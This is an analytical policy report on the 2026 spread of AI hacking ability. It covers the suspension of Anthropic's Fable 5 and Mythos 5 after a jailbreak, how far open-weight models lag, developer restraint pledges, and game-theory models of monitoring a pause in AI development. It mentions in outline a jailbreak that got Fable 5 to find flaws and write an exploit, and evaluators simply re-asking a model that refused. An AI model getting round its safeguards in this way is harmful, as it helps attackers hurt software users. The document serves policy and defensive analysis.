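Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities.

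A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, to everyone. Anthropic says the release was consistent with its 2 June statement because the filters remove Fable's special offensive ability. That is true only if the filters work, which the US government soon came to doubt.

### Eighteen days in June

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Accounts of what followed conflict. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. A source close to the company said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says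 Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

The Commerce Department's letter cutting off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. The letter imposed a licence requirement and threatened criminal and civil penalties, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic cut off every customer's access to both models because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

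The legal basis was new for an AI model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds for the directive: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule that lets the department inform a company that particular exports need a licence. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that it is unsettled whether answering a prompt from abroad counts as an export. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government can thus have a hosted model withdrawn within hours, though a court might not uphold the order if a company challenged it.

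On 13 June, the day after the letter, the Chinese developer Z.ai began offering a new model, GLM-5.2, to its coding subscribers, and it published the weights on 16 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the export controls, argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026) that the timing was no coincidence. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before the directive, so at most it chose the release date and sales pitch in response.

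The department eased its controls in stages. On 26 June, after assessing the risk that the models would reach unauthorised users, it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable and Mythos ended on 30 June, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The government had also asked for the limits that OpenAI placed on GPT-5.6 in June, DW reports.

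By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to major models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

### Who lost access

freedomtomato (2026), a newsletter by a Connecticut goat farmer, claims that the directive changed the behaviour of only one party, the American defender who had been paying for legitimate access. Attackers could download GLM-5.2. The newsletter cites a test by the security firm Semgrep on one common flaw, where a web application fails to check whether a user may see a record. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, 32%.

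The government said it was worried about a different group. Freifeld and Shepardson reported for Reuters that, according to Lutnick's letter, officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Switching off a hosted model stops every user, including a spy with a false account. If any foreign military intelligence staff were using Fable or Mythos, the newsletter's claim is false as stated. But they lost something important only if they couldn't do the same work with another model.

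Competing developers could almost certainly match the ability described in the Amazon report. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can easily check it.

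The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February that Mythos Preview had clearly surpassed. GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits even with its safeguards intact. An attacker could therefore use it in place of an ordinary hacking assistant, but not in place of an unfiltered Mythos 5.

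The best argument for the directive is that a universal jailbreak might have followed the narrow one and unlocked everything the filters blocked. Nobody had found one by 30 June. The suspension also deprived defenders of Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although they kept Anthropic's older models. freedomtomato concedes that nobody can observe the attacks that didn't happen, and that running large open-weight models still takes scarce computing power. Even so, the suspension probably did little to hinder attackers.

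The directive did much more to change Anthropic's behaviour. According to Sacks, the government wanted to lift the controls as soon as the company fixed the jailbreak, so they worked as a penalty for releasing a model before officials were satisfied. The government could not impose that penalty on Z.ai, and the controls gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that Washington can't switch off. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. That growth began long before June, so it doesn't show how many customers the directive drove away.

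### A Chinese developer waits two weeks

In August Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it too would hold back a release, delaying the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3, a competing open-weight model, had already overtaken GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests of hacking ability, so waiting may have put Z.ai at a disadvantage. A developer outside any agreement can evidently have reasons for restraint, whether concern about harm or about its reputation. But a delay long enough to test a model still gives the world far too little time to patch its software.

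The American developers kept the filters on their public models while making vetted access broader and more useful. In August, OpenAI's specialist model had a 95% response rate, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* notes that researchers had complained about the earlier model's refusals. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers that security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Google began offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

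OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a small group of approved customers and planned to extend it to everyone in its Red tier within weeks. Shao reports that researchers using the model built working exploits for more than five times as many Linux flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. After seven months of competition, these companies had therefore converged on vetted access rather than unrestricted release, while approving more people to use stronger models.

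### Promises with a competitor clause

Developers have also written down what they will do if a rival is less careful. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

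The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

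A clause like OpenAI's can deter defection, even though it looks like an excuse to defect. In this example, two developers face the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section's table every month for a year. Each gets 0 if both comply and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −7. One developer promises restraint, and its rival defects immediately. The table below shows the average monthly payoffs, depending on when the promise lapses and the first developer defects too.

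| When the promise lapses | Rival's average | First developer's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | −7 |
| After 2 months | −2 | −3.7 |
| After 6 months | 0 | −5 |
| After 8 months | 1 | −5.7 |

If the promise never lapses, the rival gains by defecting. If it lapses within six months, defecting leaves the rival with less than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint. The rival then has reason to comply, provided it knows about the clause and expects the other developer to notice the defection in time. The clause also limits what the first developer can lose, which makes it easier to promise restraint.

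Loosening filters in response to a defection only works against a rival that loses by it. A company that sells access to a closed model loses its advantage when others loosen their filters. An open-weight developer may want wide adoption more than exclusivity, and would then have much less to lose. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market listing in January to $65 billion by 17 July, according to CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026). It is not known how much of that rise came from publishing weights, but the policy evidently didn't deter investors.

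Open weights also undermine the requirement to remain more protective than the rival. If the least careful developer publishes a model whose safeguards anyone can remove, a company can meet that requirement with almost any filter. The limit on overall risk is then the only serious constraint, but each company judges its own contribution. If five developers each add 2% to the risk, together they raise it by about 10%, though each could call its share negligible.

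Anthropic's condition differs in that it can apply even when nobody has defected, as long as a rival is close. OpenAI matched Anthropic in hacking within weeks on the AI Security Institute's tests, and if that reflects the wider race, neither company has a significant lead. Two evenly matched developers with this rule would both carry on, even if each would gladly have paused had the other done so. Anthropic can fairly reply that a developer pausing alone in a close race prevents little harm and gives the lead to someone who may be less careful. That is a good argument against pausing alone, but it also supports promising to pause if the others do. Such a promise would give rivals a reason to pause too, which a rule that depends on having a lead does not.

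### Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord

An outside authority could reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint by imposing the same delay on everyone. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release. A developer that waits that long alone risks losing its lead, given that OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview in about 16 days. If all the leading American developers wait, none of them falls behind another, although a foreign developer can still gain ground during the delay.

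The order does not oblige developers to wait. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that it disclaims licensing, so it gives officials no power to refuse a release. Its instructions bind federal agencies, which had until 1 August to produce the framework. Developers volunteer partly because trusted status is valuable and partly because of the June directive, which RUSI describes as a reminder that the government can command what companies now offer voluntarily.

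That threat is weaker than it looks, because cooperation did not protect Anthropic. The company worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch and still lost both models three days after it. A developer that expects the same treatment whether or not it volunteers has less reason to volunteer, and the order's classified threshold weakens that reason further. Anthropic has called for a statutory process with transparent rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, which would remove much of the uncertainty but would not apply outside the United States.

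On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

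Because the accord carries no legal penalty, it does little to restrain companies in a prisoner's dilemma. It could help in a stag hunt if it made each company more confident that the others will hold back. An auditor could give them that confidence, but only if its findings reach rivals and not just the audited company's board. Z.ai has not signed the accord.

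## How falling costs weaken a restriction

A restriction can weaken as the cost of acquiring the capability falls, even if the rule and everyone's view of the danger stay the same. In the four-quantity stag hunt, the net gain from defecting alone (g) was 5 and the shared harm (h1) was 6. Suppose that gain is an advantage worth 9 minus an acquisition cost of 4. Once the cost drops below 3, g exceeds h1 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost falls threefold a year, it reaches that point in about three months.

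*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, applies a similar comparison to a whole regime. Reproducing a capability tends to get cheaper once someone has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each actor weighs what the capability is worth to it against the cost of acquiring it, so as the cost falls, the capability becomes worth acquiring for actors who value it less. The regime tolerates access by some of them and has to hold back the rest. It fails if holding them back takes more effort than it can sustain.

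In an example with invented numbers, five actors want a capability that costs $100 million, and every tenfold fall in cost quadruples the number who want it. The regime tolerates ten users. Holding back each additional actor costs $2 million a year, and the regime can spend $200 million a year. The cost of the capability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Years from now | Cost of the capability | Actors who want it | Actors to hold back | Yearly cost of enforcement |
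|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 5 | 0 | $0 |
| 2.1 | $10 million | 20 | 10 | $20 million |
| 4.2 | $1 million | 80 | 70 | $140 million |
| 6.3 | $100,000 | 320 | 310 | $620 million |

The regime can afford to hold back 100 actors, a limit it passes after about 4.7 years. Halving the cost of dealing with each actor would give it about one more year. The regime could instead monitor a few cloud companies whose computers all the actors need, for a fixed $100 million a year plus $200,000 for each excluded actor. This would cost more at first, but the regime would last about 7 years. Sytsma recommends investing in this kind of enforcement, whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises.

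Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. In the example, the regime fails if the cost keeps falling, demand outgrows the access the regime tolerates, and the enforcement bill outgrows the budget, though Sytsma may define the conditions differently. If the cost stopped falling at $1 million, the regime could hold back 70 actors indefinitely for $140 million a year. Governments can do little about the long-run fall in cost, but they have more influence over tolerance and enforcement, because better defences make it safe to tolerate more users and better methods make enforcement cheaper.

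Demand rises smoothly in this example, but a published model can make it jump. If one of the 80 actors publishes its model's weights after 4.2 years, the others no longer need $1 million each, only a download and enough chips to run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000, whereas a single cluster of only a few chips can run one.

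### How much time a control buys

Suppose a capability costs C today, the cost falls by a factor of f every year, and an actor can pay B. After t years the cost is C/f^t, so the actor can afford the capability once f^t equals C/B. Taking logarithms gives

t = log(C/B) / log f.

If C is $100 million, B is $1 million and f is 3, t is log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years.

A control such as an export rule or a limit on cloud access might multiply the actor's cost by m. The actor then has to wait until f^t equals mC/B, which gives

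t = log(C/B) / log f + log m / log f.

The control therefore adds log m / log f years. This delay does not depend on C or B, so it is the same however much the capability costs and however rich the actor is. A control that multiplies the cost by five adds about 1.5 years if the cost falls threefold a year, and about 0.7 years if it falls tenfold.

Nobody knows f precisely. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms alone reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows the delay in months across that range.

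| The control multiplies the cost by | Cost falls 3-fold a year | Cost falls 10-fold a year | Cost falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| 25 | 35 | 17 | 9 |

Doubling the delay requires squaring the multiplier, for instance from 5 to 25, so each extra month of delay is harder to achieve than the last. Slowing the fall in cost works better against actors who are still far from affording the capability. If f dropped from 3 to 2, the actor with $1 million would wait 6.6 years instead of 4.2. But slowing the fall would probably require restricting research, which is much more intrusive than restricting sales.

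The formula assumes that the control is in force when the actor would otherwise have bought the capability, so it gives the same delay for a control that starts in year four as for one that starts today. But actors who see a control coming can stockpile chips, as Barnett expects some states to do before a global ban. Smuggling would also lower m over time, and a control does not stop an actor who already has a copy.

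### How far open-weight models lag

Most outsiders will never train a frontier model, so their access depends on how soon someone publishes a comparable one. Researchers have measured this replication lag in several ways.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months, or about 7 points, and by May 2026 it put the lag for the period since January at four months, or 8 points. The difference may not mean much, because each score is uncertain by several points. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. The central scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 fall within that range, although OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

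Falling training costs may also explain why the lag is so short. In Epoch's data, an earlier version, Kimi K2.5, scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, and Epoch estimates that it took less than a tenth of the computation to train. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and a single pair of models is weak evidence of how fast costs fall in general, since companies differ in how efficiently they train.

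The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures the lag in hacking alone. It compares models on 70 narrow tasks, some suited to a novice with a technical background and others to an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

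AISI also ran each model ten times on its simulated attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such simulations, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The comparison on narrow tasks also has the least data at expert level, which matters most, because only eight of the 70 tasks are that difficult.

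AISI's internal tests found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months. The later figure of 4 to 7 months looks like a clear narrowing, but Epoch's separate index of hacking ability gives a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published on 16 October 2026, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

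Open-weight models do not always catch up faster in general ability than in hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in overall ability but only four months behind in hacking. The measured lag evidently depends as much on the choice of tests as on the subject. In Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 showed no lag on a test of finding flaws, scoring 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8%. On a test of building exploits, however, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78%.

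Timing also affects the figures. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. After a jump at the frontier, the lag grows each month until an open-weight model catches up. This may partly explain why Epoch's figure is longer. Epoch's general figure is also an average over several months, while the hacking figures depend on one or two models.

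An attacker may be able to shorten the lag by spending more on tokens. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and measured their ability by the length of task they could handle, in human working time. The Decoder reports that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long. But GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 10.5 hours instead of 3.1 when the researchers allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million. At that rate of doubling, the increase is equivalent to about ten months of progress. If open-weight models respond similarly to extra tokens, an attacker who pays for them can more than make up for the lag.

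Attempting an attack is cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt at the simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards were only a minor obstacle. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, AISI asked again.

Large open-weight models still need expensive hardware, so the cloud companies that rent it out can notice some misuse. That may not last. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less, and people can run these at home, where nobody monitors their use.

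### What the delay is for

A lag of a few months is useless to a government that hopes to keep a capability out of the wrong hands permanently. In April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner proposed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society use the lag to adapt. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes it as society's chance to adapt after someone first demonstrates a capability, usually at high cost. Toner considers this strategy more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. Sytsma gives much the same advice on economic grounds, arguing that controls provide a limited time that governments should use to build defences.

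The buffer is long enough only if defenders can adapt before it ends. If they need 12 months and the lag is 5, attackers have the capability for 7 months before defences are ready. If cost alone determines the lag, the delay formula gives the cost multiplier needed to close this gap. It is about 1.9 if the cost falls threefold a year, 3.8 if it falls tenfold and 11 if it falls sixtyfold.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example of a defender that used its time. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025, and shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's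 *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which creates a new risk for users until they install the update. Security researchers call this period the patch gap. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them without human help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code.

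Epoch later showed that attackers no longer need a restricted model to turn published fixes into exploits. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. To be attacked, a user would only have had to visit a malicious website. So Mozilla, which has perhaps the best record of any defender at finding its own flaws, was still exposed until its fixes shipped. The software developer jyn made the same point in September, when a cheaper version of GLM-5.3 came out, writing that finding and fixing flaws had become quick and that the hard part left was deploying the fixes.

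In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that a dramatic acceleration of cyber threats was only months away. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that the agencies no longer believed anyone could limit dangerous AI capabilities to benign users. His title overstates the situation in June, when the best open-weight model matched closed models from February and defenders were still using the extra months that the restriction on Mythos had given them.

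### The disclosures of October 2026

In October 2026, which became known as "Black October", researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a software development platform. These disclosures prompted Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, to re-examine his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after its weights came out. He had believed that an open Mythos would have meant more incidents but no step change in risk.

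After October, Lambert still largely held to this, though he admitted he was nervous. He conceded that "fine" was a poor description of a costly, forced change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were under strain, but took it as a sign that the system was working. He also gave little weight to a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, since hackers have always plagued that industry. He pointed out that Epoch's Firefox exploit is only one step in an attack, because someone still has to get victims to visit the website.

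The surge in disclosures is hard to interpret. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, so one would expect a surge if defenders were making good use of their tools, but also if they were racing attackers to the same flaws. The number of break-ins before a fix arrived would be more informative, but victims often don't know about a break-in or don't report it. There is some evidence that attackers have used open-weight tools. Axios reports that in August researchers at the company Dream found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

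Lambert's original argument had a weakness even before October. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months when GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws by then. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened in April, when those flaws were still open, and may even be evidence that the restriction worked. GLM-5.3 is also worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits, if Z.ai's figures are right, so its release was a milder test than Lambert assumed.

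### Changes that governments could not undo

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written elsewhere on how to halt dangerous AI development. He asks a broader question than Sytsma: whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they one day decide they need to. The regime he considers bans training runs above a certain size and requires states to keep all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. He lists 15 developments that would undermine it and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

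| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Developers learn to defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less computation, or models gain ability by running for longer | Developers train one model across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
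| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can operate by itself | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; threats of punishment lack credibility |

The changes in the first column all involve information, which people can copy and cannot unlearn. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and developers have no known way to prove they have deleted them all, so Barnett would rather stop a dangerous model from being trained than contain it afterwards. Training needs a large cluster that inspectors could find, but the finished model can run on a small one.

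Better algorithms gradually erase this distinction. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a single chip of the same kind could train it in the same time after about 10.5 years. If efficiency improves sixtyfold a year, that would be possible after 2.8 years. Barnett is particularly worried about models that can automate AI research, because they would speed up this progress. They would increase f in the delay formula, so every later control would produce a shorter delay.

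Barnett also argues that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping the number of chip producers small and requiring developers to report what their models can do. He thinks the burden of these measures is relatively small and stresses that they don't amount to a halt. His ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the same uncertainty means that governments could act years before they need to. Acting too early would matter less if the burden is as small as he thinks, but he doesn't estimate it.

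Barnett and Sytsma draw different lessons from falling costs. Barnett sees them as a reason to build the means of restraint before it's too late. Sytsma expects control over the models themselves to fade and wants governments to concentrate on the other things an attacker needs to cause harm, which may stay scarce after the models become cheap. This advice works well for biology, since a weapon requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, but less well for hacking, because an attacker with a good model needs little more than a computer and a target with outdated software.

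### Whether staying ahead is enough

It may not matter that restrictions keep expiring if the leaders always have something better. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's general index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind, defenders can search their software with the newest model before attackers can search it with an older one. Each new capability then gives defenders a new adaptation buffer.

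Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. eWeek reports that Z.ai has published a record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

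Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A lead at the frontier protects organizations that, like Mozilla, have access to the best model and the staff to act on what it finds. A small hospital may have neither, and may still be running software with flaws that someone else fixed months ago.

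The argument also assumes that, between attacker and defender, the one with the better model wins. This is often true in hacking, since a defender who finds a flaw first can close it. For a biological weapon, the attacker's model only has to be good enough to help make one, and it makes little difference if someone else has a better model. AISI's findings and Epoch's cyber index cover only hacking, so a government would have to guess how long a restriction on biological capabilities will last.

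## Detecting a violation in time to respond

When two governments agree to stop developing a capability, each has to worry that the other will continue in secret. Discovering a secret project helps only if there is still time to act. Inspectors who find it after ten months are too late if it needs only eight and a half to overtake the other side.

In 1989, the United States was negotiating START, a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons. American officials distinguished collecting information from judging how much a violation matters and having countermeasures ready in time, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in AI development around the need to respond in time.

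### How long a lead lasts

In Gan's main example, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop making their AI more capable and continue only their safety research. If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps most when the gap is wide. Closing the last part of the gap depends on the follower's own research, which is slow because the follower has less computing power. The follower therefore takes 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, twice the original lead.

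If research speeds stayed constant, the catch-up time would equal the lead multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. When diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress (u = 3.9), the multiplier is 2. When u is close to zero, the multiplier is close to 1, so a six-month lead lasts about six months.

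The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time at zero in the main example. The window shrinks during the pause, even though neither side's AI improves, because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the pace of research every year. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips with which to close the same gap in capability. It would need 8.61 months to catch up if it began a year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it began after two years. A government that watched only the gap in capability would not notice the window shrinking, because the gap stays the same throughout the pause.

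### What deterrence costs

Each country gets C = 2.5 if both keep the pause and R = 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret and meets no response gets T = 3.2, and its rival, which kept the pause, gets S = 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race.

Monitoring exposes a secret project at an average rate of m findings per month. If findings arrive at random, the chance that at least one arrives within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). After a finding, the compliant country restarts its programme, and the cheat gets R. If no finding arrives in time, the cheat gets T. Keeping the pause is therefore at least as good as cheating if

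C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T.

Rearranging gives the deterrence condition

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The quantity ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. With Gan's payoffs, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, deterrence requires 0.0319 findings per month, or about one every 31 months. At that rate, the chance of catching a secret project in time is 32%. This is enough because a cheater gains 0.7 if the project succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, and so only breaks even with a 68% chance of success.

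That 68% also means that a country which tried anyway would probably succeed. Cutting that chance to 10% would take ln(10)/12, or 0.19 findings per month, six times as many. Monitoring at the lower rate also provides little reassurance. If a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has been cheating for a year, and monitoring found nothing in that year, it should still put the chance at about 15%.

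Monitoring costs each country ηm, and Gan sets η at 27. Neither country will pay more than it gains from cooperating, so

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

The limit is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would make each country lose 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

Voluntary cooperation is possible only while the monitoring needed for deterrence costs no more than the countries will pay. With these payoffs, the window has to be at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). The follower's window falls to that length in month 18.9.

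| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for the monitoring. Even before month 18.9, cooperation in the model can last but isn't guaranteed, because both countries race if each expects the other to cheat.

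### Whether the other side would restart

Deterrence also requires a credible threat, meaning a punishment that the punisher would prefer to carry out once the violation has happened. In Gan's game the punishment is to restart the race, so R has to exceed S. A country that restarts recovers a share of control over the future, but it pays for development and makes a catastrophe more likely. Restarting is worthwhile if

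(1 − p2)χZ > (c − d) + (p2 − p1)Y.

Here p1 is the chance of catastrophe if one country advances, and p2 is the chance if both do. Z is the value of control, and χ is the share of control the country would win in a race. The cost of racing is c, the cost of waiting is d, and Y is the value of surviving, whoever is in control. In the main example, p1 is 20%, p2 is 40%, χ is a half, Z is 4, c − d is 0.6 and Y is 1. The left side is then 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the threat is credible.

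The threat can fail if racing is too dangerous. In the scenario from which Gan takes the speed of AI progress, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The left side then drops to 0.4, less than the extra development cost alone. The leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing, and no amount of monitoring deters a follower that knows this. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to work, but cooperation lasts only until month 10.4. A greater shared danger can therefore make restraint harder by making the punishment too dangerous to carry out, although it can also make restraint easier, as in the stag hunt. Gan leaves out other responses a government might have, such as sabotage.

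### Near-equal rivals and other changes

Gan varies the example to see which assumptions matter most.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
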